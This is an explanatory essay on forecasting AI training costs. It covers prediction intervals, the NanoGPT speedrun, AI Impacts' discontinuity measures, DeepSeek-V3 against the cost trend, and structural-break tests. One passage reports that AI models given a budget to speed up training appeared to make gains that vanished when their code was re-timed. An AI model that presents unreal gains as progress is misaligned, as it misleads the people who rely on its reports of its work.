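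If the growth rate of compute doubles in log terms, compute grows 25-fold in the next year instead of fivefold. The calendar forecast is still $3.65, but the compute forecast is $11 divided by 25^0.69, which is $1.21. A new model that costs $1.21 would be a third of the calendar forecast and below its 95% interval of $1.40 to $9.50, calculated earlier for a K of 0.40, but it would match the compute forecast.

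But the compute forecast is also less certain. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, the part of the error that comes from a misjudged slope grows with the square of future production growth relative to past growth, so doubling the growth quadruples it. The 95% interval around $1.21 then runs from about $0.31 to $4.70, which includes the calendar forecast of $3.65. A price of $3.65 would have been consistent with both laws, so one year of heavy spending may not settle which is right.

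AI progress might also resemble progress in wartime munitions, with half tied to time and half to experience. The forecast would then be about $2.10, close to the $2 figure for the model that looked like a possible surprise in the original example.

Checking a point against both trends can also reveal surprises that the calendar hides:

| Growth in cumulative compute | Cost of the new model | Calendar forecast | Compute forecast | Likely reading |
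|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | $3.65 | $3.65 | $3.65 | The old trend continues |
| 25× | $1.21 | $3.65 | $1.21 | Spending surged |
| 5× | $1.21 | $3.65 | $3.65 | Methods improved unusually fast, or the data are wrong |
| 1.8× | $3.65 | $3.65 | $7.35 | Methods improved faster while spending stalled |

In the last row, the industry uses only as much compute as it did the year before, so the running total grows 1.8-fold. The new model is exactly on the calendar trend, but it needs half as much compute as the compute trend implied.

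Which trend matters more depends on the decision. A regulator's compute threshold goes out of date just as quickly whether spending or better methods reduced the compute needed for a given capability. The cause matters more to someone forecasting the next few years, because a surge in spending is likely to end when money or chips run short, while a better method could keep producing gains.

### Poor and secret inputs

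The main objection to using compute is that most figures are outside estimates, whereas model release dates are public and exact. Developers disclose even less about experiments than about training. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars into FLOP by guessing which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them. In one variant of their forecast, they assume that training takes a tenth of the total.

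Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, modeled decades of AI progress from computing capacity and the number of researchers. They had no record of how much of that capacity went to AI, so they assumed a constant share. Their own evidence suggests that the share grew, since Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

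They also disagree with Whitfill and colleagues about which input matters. They use the share of revenue that research organizations spend on wages to infer that a 1% increase in computing capacity raises research output by only about 0.2%, while a 1% increase in researchers raises it by 0.8%. If so, a surge in compute without a surge in hiring should speed up progress much less than in the example above.

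In the toy series, a twofold error in the estimate of compute growth would shift the forecast by a factor of 1.6, enough to create a surprise or hide one. Secrecy also makes the compute explanation too flexible, because a forecaster can explain any cheap model by supposing that its developer spent more than anyone knew.

A forecaster can limit this by fixing w from the earlier data and working out how much compute growth the new point would require. Cumulative compute would have to have grown 25-fold in a year for the $1.21 model and about 12-fold for the $2 model. The calculation doesn't require the developer's secret figures, and the forecaster can compare the result with public information on chip sales and data centers.

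## Setting error bars on a forecast of AI costs

A trend over time or compute gives a single figure for next year's cost, and a forecaster still has to put a range around it. For a capability that costs $100 today and whose cost has fallen about threefold each year for eight years, the drift μ is −1.10, the window m is 8, and the central forecast for next year is $33.

### Building the interval

1. Choose the series. It should follow one capability level, in one unit, at equal intervals, and should track either the cheapest model or the average one throughout. Leave the new model out.
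2. Estimate the drift and the volatility from the m yearly changes in log cost. With so few changes, divide by m − 1 instead of m when averaging the squared deviations for K.
3. Add the error from the short window. This raises the variance of a τ-year forecast from K²τ to K²(τ + τ²/m), and the multiplier for the interval comes from the Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.
4. Add measurement error. If each recorded log cost is off by an independent random amount with standard deviation s, add 2s²(1 + τ/m + τ²/m²) to the variance.
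5. Widen for autocorrelation. Replace τ + τ²/m with A*/(1 + θ²), from the model in which a share θ of each shock repeats a year later.

The example uses eight yearly changes, which require nine yearly prices, but the price of matching GPT-4 goes back only to March 2023. Monthly prices would improve the estimate of K but not the estimate of the drift. The drift is calculated from only the first and last prices, so its error depends on how many years the record spans.

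With exact cost figures (s = 0), θ at 0.63 and a horizon of one year, the numbers are:

- τ + τ²/m = 1 + 1/8 = 1.125
- 1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ² = 1 + 1.1025 + 0.3969 = 2.499
- A* = 2.499 × 1.125 − 1.26 = 1.552
- A*/(1 + θ²) = 1.552/1.397 = 1.111, with a square root of 1.054

The multiplier for seven degrees of freedom is 2.365, so the interval extends 2.365 × 1.054 × K, or about 2.49K, on each side of the central forecast in log cost.

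### K decides the verdict

The straight line that Farmer and Lafond fitted to 53 technologies gives K = 0.02 + 0.76 × 1.10, or 0.86. The interval for the change in log cost is then −1.10 ± 2.14, or −3.24 to 1.04, so next year's cost should lie between about 1/25 of today's and 2.8 times today's. With a K of 0.3, the range is about 1/6 to 1/1.4 of today's cost. Their alternative fit, a curve through the logarithms of both quantities, gives a K of 0.54.

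The last column below shows how often a model at $10 or less would appear if the trend had not changed at all.

| K | Where it comes from | 95% interval for next year | Chance of $10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | Straight line through 53 technologies | $4 to $280 | 11% |
| 0.54 | Curve through the same technologies | $9 to $129 | 4% |
| 0.30 | A steadier technology | $16 to $70 | 0.3% |

A tenfold fall in one year is unremarkable in the top row, but in the bottom row it would be expected only once in several centuries. The threshold between an unremarkable fall and a surprising one is a K of about 0.48.

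With a K of 0.86, the interval also includes prices well above today's, so the forecaster couldn't rule out that AI will get more expensive next year.

We can't tell from the historical relation which K is right, because a drift of −1.10 is steeper than any in the data. The line and the curve diverge more at steeper drifts. At the drift of −2.6 that Roodman and Bye's price data imply, the line gives a K of 2.0 and the curve gives 1.0. A K of 2.0 would put the 95% limits a factor of about 145 above and below the central forecast, so no model would ever count as a surprise.

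If a series is long enough, its own volatility is better evidence than volatility borrowed from other technologies. Eight changes are barely enough, because the true K could be anywhere from about two-thirds to twice the measured value. The Student t multiplier already allows for this uncertainty. A forecaster who borrows K from other technologies could argue for the smaller normal multiplier, 1.96, but individual technologies stray so far from the fitted line that the larger Student t multiplier seems safer.

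There is little evidence on AI itself. The AlexNet record was much more volatile than the historical relation predicts. Records that improve in uneven jumps, as that one did, probably need wider error bars than the relation gives, while an average over many models should need narrower ones.

### Measurement error and carry-over

If outside estimates of training compute are right to within about 50% nineteen times out of twenty, s is about 0.2. The interval for a K of 0.3 then widens from $16–$70 to $12–$94, while the interval for a K of 0.86 hardly changes. If the estimates are accurate only to within a factor of three, the interval for a K of 0.3 becomes as wide as the error-free interval for a K of 0.86. An error that large is quite possible. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* assumes that GPT-2's training made ten passes through its data, and says the compute could be three times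 higher or lower.

A forecaster can count the same error twice, because random errors in the figures also make the yearly changes look more erratic, adding 2s² to the measured K². If s is 0.2 and the measured K is 0.3, almost all of the apparent volatility is measurement error, and the true K is only about 0.1. Subtracting 2s² from K² before adding the error back in step 4 avoids the double count. A borrowed K doesn't need this correction.

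Step 4 also assumes that errors fall on both sides, but a series of record lows includes mostly errors that make the measurements too low. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR timed their final code again. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found real gains of about 1.5% and 1%, respectively.

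Carry-over makes almost no difference one year ahead. It slightly lowers the factor multiplying K², from 1.125 to 1.111, because part of next year's shock is already in the data used to estimate the drift. It matters over longer horizons. Five years ahead, with a K of 0.3, the interval runs from 3 cents to $5.60 with carry-over and from 5 cents to $3.10 without it. Farmer and Lafond warn that their formula with carry-over is only approximate for short windows. One reason is that neighboring changes resemble each other, which makes a short window understate K. A window of eight changes understates it by about 6%, so all these intervals should be slightly wider.

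### How to tell whether the intervals are right

A forecaster's 95% intervals are calibrated if about one outcome in twenty falls outside them. If more do, the intervals are too narrow, and if hardly any do over a long run, they are too wide. The same test works at any level, so half of all outcomes should fall inside a 50% interval.

Testing whether 95% intervals are calibrated takes many forecasts. Over 20 independent forecasts, a calibrated forecaster has about a 36% chance of no misses and less than a 2% chance of four or more. Over 100, the number of misses is usually between one and nine. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies which found that intervals based on how well a model fits past data tend to be too narrow.

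Calibration alone isn't enough, because a forecaster could get a perfect calibration score for 95% intervals by predicting a price between a cent and a million dollars nineteen times and an impossible price the twentieth time. Of two calibrated forecasters, the one with narrower intervals knows more.

Nobody appears to have published a test that goes back to an earlier date, forecasts AI costs from there and counts the misses. The figures in the previous sections, such as the 2-fold to 50-fold range for yearly algorithmic progress, describe uncertainty about a past rate, not the error in a forecast. Such a test would also have little data, because most series cover only two or three years. The same few models often set the records at several capability levels, so ten series may amount to only two or three independent tests.

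The closest study, *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023), looked at world records in speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. It found that improvements in these records follow a power law, which the paper used to forecast records left out when fitting the model. The forecasts beat a baseline that predicts no improvement, which earlier work had failed to do. The odds of beating it by chance were less than one in 100,000.

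*Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* also tested its model on machine-learning benchmarks. According to its summary, there was too little data over time to establish a power law, though the model again beat a constant prediction. Those benchmarks measure performance rather than cost. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also forecasts ability, with 95% intervals out to October 2028, so the outcome of that forecast is still unknown.

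### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as quickly as possible, has a history good enough for a small test. Every run uses eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on the same set of web text. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) lists every record with its date. The first, from May 28, 2024, is 45 minutes, the time of a training program by Andrej Karpathy.

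With the chips and the target fixed, training time measures the resources needed to reach a given capability. It is also a fair measure of compute. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that almost all the savings in training time came from using fewer FLOP, and that other gains contributed only a factor of about 1.1.

The first 41 records cover 17 months, to October 24, 2025. These are some of them:

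| Record | Date | Time (minutes) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 28, 2024 | 45 | Starting point |
| 2 | June 6, 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate, rotary embeddings |
| 3 | October 4, 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new optimizer |
| 7 | October 18, 2024 | 12.0 | Newer version of the PyTorch software |
| 12 | November 19, 2024 | 5.03 | A faster way to compute attention |
| 21 | January 26, 2025 | 2.933 | Smaller batches |
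| 21, re-timed | May 24, 2025 | 3.014 | New timing rules and software |
| 28 | August 23, 2025 | 2.812 | Sparse attention gate |
| 41 | October 24, 2025 | 2.345 | NorMuon, a variant of Muon |

Even this series has measurement problems. The organizers changed the timing rules after record 21, which raised that record's time by almost 3% with no change to the method. Several later records improved on the previous one by less than that. Entrants must normally run their code enough times to show that it reaches the target loss, but the organizers waived this for changes that affected only the software's speed. Records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, turned out to have missed the target slightly, with a loss of about 3.281. The organizers let them stand because their own re-timing had probably caused the miss.

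### A forecast from January 2025

The model requires equal time steps, so this forecast uses the record standing at the end of each month. At the end of January 2025, halfway through the list, a forecaster had nine month-end values and therefore eight changes, the same window as in the worked example.

The monthly changes in log time were −0.36, 0, 0, 0, −0.96, −0.95, −0.27 and −0.20. The drift is −0.34 a month, which would make training 60 times faster in a year, and K is 0.40 a month. Starting from 3.014 minutes, the time of record 21 under the later rules, and with θ at 0.63, the forecasts are:

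| Month | Central forecast | 95% interval | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2.1 minutes | 47 seconds to 5.8 minutes | 3.01 minutes |
| May 2025 | 46 seconds | 2 seconds to 15 minutes | 2.97 minutes |
| July 2025 | 23 seconds | 0.4 seconds to 21 minutes | 2.82 minutes |
| October 2025 | 8 seconds | 0.04 seconds to 33 minutes | 2.35 minutes |

The actual record fell inside the interval in all nine months. Refitting the model each month and forecasting only the next month, which is closer to what Farmer and Lafond did, also gives no misses in nine forecasts.

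All nine outcomes fell within their forecast intervals, but this is very weak evidence that the intervals were calibrated. A calibrated forecaster would have no misses in nine independent forecasts 63% of the time, and these nine aren't independent, because they share a starting point and a mistaken drift. All nine central forecasts were too optimistic, the last by a factor of 17. The intervals contained the outcomes only because they were extremely wide. A forecast of no further progress would have been closer in every month, and within 30% of the outcome in the last.

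A forecaster would have done better to ignore the contest's own trend and use the 2.7-fold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues published in 2024. That rate gives 1.43 minutes for October 2025, which is off by a factor of 1.6. Eight months of contest data were a poor guide to the rate of progress. The published rate, which came from a much longer history, was far more accurate even though it described other models.

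Counting records instead of months changes the result. The first 21 records give 20 changes, with a drift of −0.137 per record and a K of 0.117. The intervals for the next 20 records contain the first ten outcomes but miss the last ten, the eleventh only narrowly. For record 41, the central forecast is 12 seconds and the upper limit is 97 seconds, but the actual time was 141 seconds. Ten misses in twenty is a clear failure, even allowing for the overlap between the forecasts.

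The two counts differ because only the monthly one includes the waiting time between records. Months without a record make progress look very erratic, which widens the intervals. When progress is measured by record, every step is an improvement by definition, so K is small. A forecaster in January 2025 would have had no obvious reason to prefer either count.

The best power-law fit to the first 21 records has training time falling almost exactly in inverse proportion to the record number. It predicts a training time of about 1.5 minutes for record 41. That is off by a factor of 1.5, while the prediction from a constant drift per record was off by a factor of 12. The power law doesn't predict when record 41 will arrive.

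### Why a contest strains the model

The random walk assumes a steady drift and independent shocks, but the speedrun's monthly progress is hard to treat as independent draws from one bell curve. There were no records between June and October 2024, then nineteen in under four months, then none for another four months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the record as staying near three minutes until July 2025. September 2025 alone brought eleven new records.

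Much of the unevenness comes from who was working at the time. METR found in July 2026 that ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speedup. One of the two contributors it interviewed was active from about September or October until December, and tried something most days. When a person like that arrives or loses interest, the drift changes. Companies that sell AI models also have bursts and lulls, but having payrolls and customers keeps their work steadier, and an industry-wide price series averages over many companies.

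The kind of work behind the records also changed. METR (2026) analyzed the first 77 records and classified most of the first 20 as imported or adapted from existing research. Muon was the only invention among them, while about a third of the later records were inventions. Progress in the eight months before January 2025 therefore mostly reflected how fast volunteers could apply a limited supply of known techniques to an old training program.

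METR's cost estimates are consistent with this. Each 1% of speedup took about $200 of labor before record 19 and about $2,500, or roughly 16 hours of work, afterwards. The later figure stayed fairly stable while the training time halved, so progress since then may be more predictable per hour of effort than per month. But the hours are rough estimates based on two interviews and an AI model's reading of the code, and the model's estimates were about 37% lower than what the contributors reported. Also, nobody in January 2025 knew how many hours volunteers would put in.

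The contest's incentives affect the size of each step too. Entrants get credit for any improvement, so they have reason to submit a small gain at once instead of combining several into a larger record. Failed attempts aren't recorded. The value of 0.63 for θ also comes from yearly data on other technologies. Some of the carry-over in that data comes from averaging prices over each year, and month-end records aren't averaged.

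### A second start, in October 2025

Later results allow one more check. The changes from February to October 2025 give a drift of −0.028 a month, or 1.4-fold a year, and a K of 0.046. Starting from the October record of 141 seconds, the same procedure gives:

| Date | Central forecast | 95% interval | Actual record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 122 seconds | 83 to 180 | 85.6 | METR |
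| May 2026 | 116 seconds | 71 to 190 | 81.2 | djdumpling |
| June 2026 | 113 seconds | 65 to 194 | 77.3 | Wang |

The May figure comes from *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), a student's account of a record they worked on. The June figure comes from a post by Wang (2026), which credits an AI-driven research effort.

All three fall inside their intervals, which this time are narrow enough to be of some use. But the March record is only just inside. Without the carry-over term, the lower limit would have been 91 seconds and the record would have counted as a surprise. The errors are again all in one direction, but these forecasts are too slow, whereas the January 2025 forecasts were too fast.

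At this pace, timing error starts to matter. The May record improved on the previous one by about 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%. A gain that small is easy to detect on a single machine, where ten runs of the old code differed by only about 0.1 seconds, but not across machines. The old record's official time was about 81.8 seconds, and djdumpling measured 80.4 seconds on newer chips and 85.9 on rented H100s. The 5% gap between the official time and the H100 time is larger than K for a typical month, so a forecaster who mixed times from different machines could mistake a change of machine for a month of progress.

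## Measuring the size of a one-off jump

When a model lands outside its prediction interval, the forecaster still has to measure the jump. One measure is how many years of ordinary progress the jump represents. Another is how unlikely the result was under the forecast. The two often disagree, and the gap is large for AI because its costs fall so fast.

### Years of progress at once

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know how often technologies leap ahead of their past trends, as a baseline for judging whether AI might do so. Katja Grace and colleagues give the results in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which they last revised substantially in 2020, and the procedure in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They worked as follows:

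1. They collected about 90 suggested examples, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, from the public and from their own searches.
2. For some of these they chose a metric, such as the cotton one person could gin in a day, and looked for a historical record of it.
3. At each point in the record they worked out the past rate of progress, treating the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve. If the rate had clearly changed, they used only the recent stretch.
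4. They divided the progress since the last point by that rate and subtracted the years that had actually passed. The result is the size of the jump in years.
5. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large.
6. A researcher judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend.

In their worked example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is 100 years of progress, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years, just short of large. For log cost, the same calculation is

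jump in years = (fall in log cost) / |μ| − τ

where μ is the drift and τ the number of years since the last point.

Subtracting the time since the previous record matters when records fall in steps. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 4.8-fold in 2017, after three years without a new record. It had previously fallen about 2.1-fold a year, and at that rate a 4.8-fold drop takes a little over two years. Since the wait was longer than that, the drop is not a jump by this method.

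Grace and colleagues applied the method to 38 trends:

| Size of jump | All jumps found | Robust jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 years | 49 | 6 |
| More than 100 years | 39 | 14 |
| Total | 88 | 20 |

The 14 large robust jumps came from only ten events, since one event can move several trends. Among them were the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, which put the speed of short messages 2,085 years ahead of trend, and the first nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of trend. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one such jump. That share is higher than it would be for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they thought likely to jump.

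AlexNet's 2012 result on the ImageNet test, often remembered as the start of modern AI, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in the previous two years' results. The ratings of the best chess program also rose without a ten-year jump from 1984 to 2018.

### Ships and the shape of the trend

The size of a jump in years depends heavily on the curve the researcher extends. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* covers the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876. Measured against a straight line up to 1804 and an exponential curve afterwards, their tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, jumped more than ten years ahead of the trend eleven times. The biggest jump, 77 years, came with the iron-hulled HMS Warrior in 1860.

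A hyperbola fits the same data about as well as an exponential, since 1 divided by the cube of tonnage lies roughly on a straight line. Measured against the hyperbola, there are no jumps of more than ten years. The growth rate was rising, so each exponential forecast was too low and ordinary ships looked like jumps. Eleven jumps in the same direction should have made a forecaster question the exponential curve before concluding that the ships were unusual.

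But the hyperbola removes jumps partly because of its shape. It reaches infinity in about 1869, so it predicts a ship of any size by then, and no ship launched in 1860 could be more than about nine years early. The SS Great Eastern, a civilian ship launched in 1858, had about six times the tonnage of the largest warship, but by this measure it could be at most about 11 years early.

| What the researcher measures | Trend used for comparison | Size of jump |
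|---|---|---|
| Tonnage | Warships, exponential | 416 years |
| Displacement (weight) | Warships, exponential | 407 years |
| Displacement (weight) | Warships, hyperbola | 13 years |
| Tonnage | Warships, hyperbola | 11 years |
| Length | Earlier ships | About 40 years |

The last row is an independent check from Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*. It fits the later record, since nobody built a longer ship than the Great Eastern until 1899, 41 years later. The Great Eastern was an outlier on all of these measures, and the 11 years in the table is the largest value the hyperbola allows.

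A sixfold gain counts as 416 years of progress only because the exponential trend for warships was about 0.4% a year. If the cost of an AI capability normally falls threefold a year, a sixfold drop is about 20 months of progress.

### How unlikely the point was

The other measure divides the distance from the forecast by the standard deviation of the forecast error. AI Impacts used it implicitly in its "robust" label, since a researcher who calls a trend too noisy to judge is estimating its volatility by eye.

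The two measures are closely related. A jump of J years puts the log cost |μ|J below the forecast, so

standard deviations = J × |μ| / (K × √(τ + τ²/m))

For a forecast one year ahead from a long record, the square root is close to 1, so multiplying a jump in years by the ratio of the drift to the volatility, K, gives its size in standard deviations. The table shows the size of a ten-year jump in standard deviations for three technologies. The first uses the K of 0.86 that Farmer and Lafond's straight line gives for a threefold yearly fall, the second has a slow trend and the volatility of solar panels, and the third has the drift and volatility of US milk.

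| Trend | Extra gain in a ten-year jump | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year, K = 0.86 | 59,000× | 13 |
| 2% a year, K = 0.15 | 1.2× | 1.3 |
| 2% a year, K = 0.02 | 1.2× | 10 |

In the middle row, a technology should produce a ten-year jump by chance about one year in eleven. Many of the 68 jumps that the AI Impacts researchers did not consider robust probably look like this. In the milk row, the same 1.2-fold gain would be extraordinary. A slow trend therefore makes a ten-year jump meaningless only when the data are also noisy.

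For AI, a ten-year threshold is far too high. Suppose a capability costs $100 today and is forecast to cost $33 next year. To be ten years ahead of the trend, a model released next year would have to provide it for about a twentieth of a cent. A model that provided it for $10 would be only 1.1 years ahead. Yet with a K of 0.30 and eight years of data, the chance of a price that low under the old trend is about 0.3%, so even a 1.1-year jump would be strong evidence against that trend.

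Chess engine ratings rose so steadily that a 2008 result stands out although it was only four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet is harder to judge because the ImageNet contest had run only twice before 2012. That gives a single yearly change, which isn't enough to estimate how much progress varies from year to year. We can estimate roughly how many years ahead of the trend AlexNet was, but not how improbable that was.

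The number of years a model is ahead of trend is still useful to someone who has to act on the jump. If a model arrives two years early, a regulator's compute threshold is out of date two years early, however likely that was. The jump's improbability matters for judging whether the old trend can explain the model.

### False alarms

Even when nothing unusual happens, one outcome in forty should fall below a 95% interval. If a forecaster follows four benchmarks at 20 score levels each and checks all 80 series once a year, on average two will look like breakthroughs each year by chance. If the series were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given year would be 87%.

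Alarms at neighboring score levels aren't independent, because the same few models set the records at those levels. The average is still two alarms a year, but they come in clusters, with none in most years and perhaps six in another. Six alarms at once can look like six separate pieces of evidence, even though one wrong compute estimate may have caused them all.

The usual remedy is to divide the allowed error rate by the number of checks. With 80 series, each gets a 0.03% chance of a false alarm below the interval instead of 2.5%. For a record with eight yearly changes, this moves the limit from 2.4 to about 5.9 standard deviations below the forecast. With a K of 0.30, the lower limit for the $100 capability drops from $16 to about $5. The $10 model looked like a clear surprise on its own, but it is inside the corrected interval. This correction is stricter than necessary when the series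 overlap, and it makes real jumps easier to miss.

The rarity of large jumps makes the problem worse. In the trends that AI Impacts studied, about 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps. If a test caught all of these and raised a false alarm for 2.5% of ordinary points, only about 36% of its alarms would be real. The share would be lower in a set of trends with fewer jumps.

Companies release dozens of models a year, and people argue in public about the one that looks most surprising without counting how many others they could have picked. The most extreme of many models will usually be further from the trend than a typical model, even if the trend hasn't changed. A forecaster who picks a model because it made headlines and then tests it as though it were the only one will overstate the surprise.

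### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and published the compute used to train it, which makes the model a good test. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final training stage. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

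The hours are plausible for a model of this size. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling formulas to V3 and gets about 2.5 million hours. Its dollar figure is lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumes cheaper computation. Amodei points out that outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the amount of text DeepSeek trained it on, so the hours remain somewhat uncertain.

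The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, as the DeepSeek report states. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* finds that final runs used a minority of R&D compute at three AI companies. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* adds the cost of collecting data and paying staff. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert also objects to how the public read the figure, but accepts that DeepSeek was clear about it.

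These omissions do less damage to a comparison between final runs, which is the one Amodei makes.

Dario Amodei argues that DeepSeek-V3 was on trend by comparing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He puts the fall in costs at fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have cost three to four times less by the time he wrote, in January 2025. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, which lowered its expected cost by a further factor of two. His estimate covers the nine to twelve months between Sonnet's training and his essay, but V3 was only seven to ten months newer than Sonnet, and over that gap costs should have fallen about 2.2- to 3.2-fold. As a precedent for V3's saving, he also notes that Sonnet's price to users was about ten times lower than that of the original GPT-4, a weaker model released 15 months earlier.

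In *Anthropic CEO*, a commentator on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, disputes the factor of two. The commentator writes that the Sonnet with the clear lead in coding was a later version than the one Amodei dates to 7–10 months before V3. If V3 matched the original Sonnet, then V3 was more efficient than Amodei allows.

The contrary reading comes from comparing V3 instead with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier, as Andrej Karpathy did in a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Meta had used 30.8 million chip hours on about the same amount of text, 11 times as many as DeepSeek, and V3 seemed to be the stronger model. Karpathy thought V3 would be highly impressive if it also did well in everyday use.

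The table shows V3 measured both ways. The calculations assume that Sonnet cost three to eight times as much as V3 and is eight and a half months older, and that V3 and Llama are equally good. The K for each trend comes from the curve through Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. The calculations leave out the error in the drift. A minus sign means that V3 was behind the trend.

| Compared with | Assumed trend | Years ahead | Standard deviations ahead |
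|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, V3 worse by a factor of two | 4× a year | −0.4 to 0.3 | −1.1 to 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, V3 equal | 4× a year | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.7× a year | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10× a year | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16× a year | 0.4 | 1.8 |

By AI Impacts' count, V3 was at most two years early, far below the ten-year threshold. How unlikely it was depends on which model we compare it with. Against Sonnet, V3 was unsurprising if we include Amodei's factor of two, and at most a borderline surprise if we don't. Against Llama, it was a huge surprise at the 2.7-fold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated from older models, and a mild one at Anson Ho's later best guess of tenfold. The 16-fold rate is at the low end of the 16- to 26-fold range that the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*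 reports for models of middling capability.

The Llama comparison is the weaker of the two. A cost series should follow the cheapest model at each level of ability, and Llama 3.1 405B was probably not the cheapest at its level. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in compute efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, so an 11-fold gap between two companies is not unusual in itself, although the spread among large developers is probably narrower.

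Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* compares V3 with a closer match, Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute and came out eight months earlier. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls 2.7-fold a year, it should have halved in that time. V3's lower compute is therefore on trend, and V3 is ahead of trend only by the amount it performed better. Epoch AI says V3 was significantly better and credits design innovations that Llama 3 70B lacked.

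On balance, the evidence supports Amodei's conclusion that V3 did not break the trend, though less firmly than he suggests. Another reason to discount V3's distance from the trend is that it was the most talked-about of many models released around that time. SemiAnalysis was also unsurprised that a December model would need less compute than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May.

### A leap that lowers no cost

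The size of a jump also depends on what the researcher measures. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy released per unit of weight, but found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. A 2026 mathematical result on matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in training AI models, shows an even sharper contrast between measures.

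That operation is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third. The textbook method for two grids with n rows and n columns takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. Mathematicians have since tried to find the lowest possible exponent. *Limits on Matrix Multiplication* (2018) gives the record at the time as 2.3728639, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives the record by 2026 as 2.371177.

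In October 2026 OpenAI proved that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible, and on November 24 it proved that no method can do better. At the pace of progress since 2018, the drop from 2.371 to 2.25 would have taken about 570 years, so it is a large jump by AI Impacts' definition. At the average pace since 1969, it would have taken 16 years. The recent pace is the better guide to what a forecaster in September 2026 would have expected, and by that measure the result was very surprising.

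Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, writes that the result would not change practical computing, because the exponent describes only how the number of steps grows as the grids become very large. The full count is a constant times n^2.25, where n is the number of rows, and the constant can be huge. For grids with 10,000 rows and columns, a plausible size in a large AI model, a method with exponent 2.25 takes fewer steps than Strassen's only if its constant is less than about 170 times as large as his.

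Pass found a simpler, fully explicit version of the October result but still calls the algorithm "galactic", with enormous constants, because of how it saves work. Strassen's method replaces eight multiplications of smaller blocks with seven, then repeats this inside each block. Pass's basic step uses c multiplications to compute c + 2 products of polynomials, but requires slightly longer inputs. With c at 10, the method can approach an exponent of 2.367 at best, barely better than the old record. With c at 100, it can approach 2.261, and it reaches 2.25 only in the limit as c grows without bound.

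Getting close to any of these exponents also requires applying the step in many variables at once, and each round then takes c^n polynomial multiplications, where n is the number of variables. With c = 10 and ten variables, a single round takes ten billion polynomial multiplications.

Methods that people might use in practice have improved far less. *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions* (2026) presents one with an exponent of 2.8016, against 2.8073 for Strassen's. It needs fewer operations than the textbook method once the grids have about 1,000 rows and columns, though according to the paper it may not yet be faster on a real computer. At that size, the lower exponent saves about 4% compared with Strassen's if the constants are equal. Tracking the exponent would have shown centuries of progress in October 2026, with no recorded change in the cost of training a model to a fixed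 standard.

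## Testing whether the rate of progress has changed

After a lasting change in the rate of progress, forecasts that use the old drift miss by a growing amount. Statisticians call such a change a structural break. They test for one by checking whether the yearly changes in log cost before and after some date differ by more than ordinary scatter would produce.

### A break at a known date

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. Fit one average to all n changes and add up the squared deviations from it, S₁. Then fit separate averages before and after the break and add up the squared deviations again, S₂. The test statistic is

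F = (S₁ − S₂) / [S₂ / (n − 2)]

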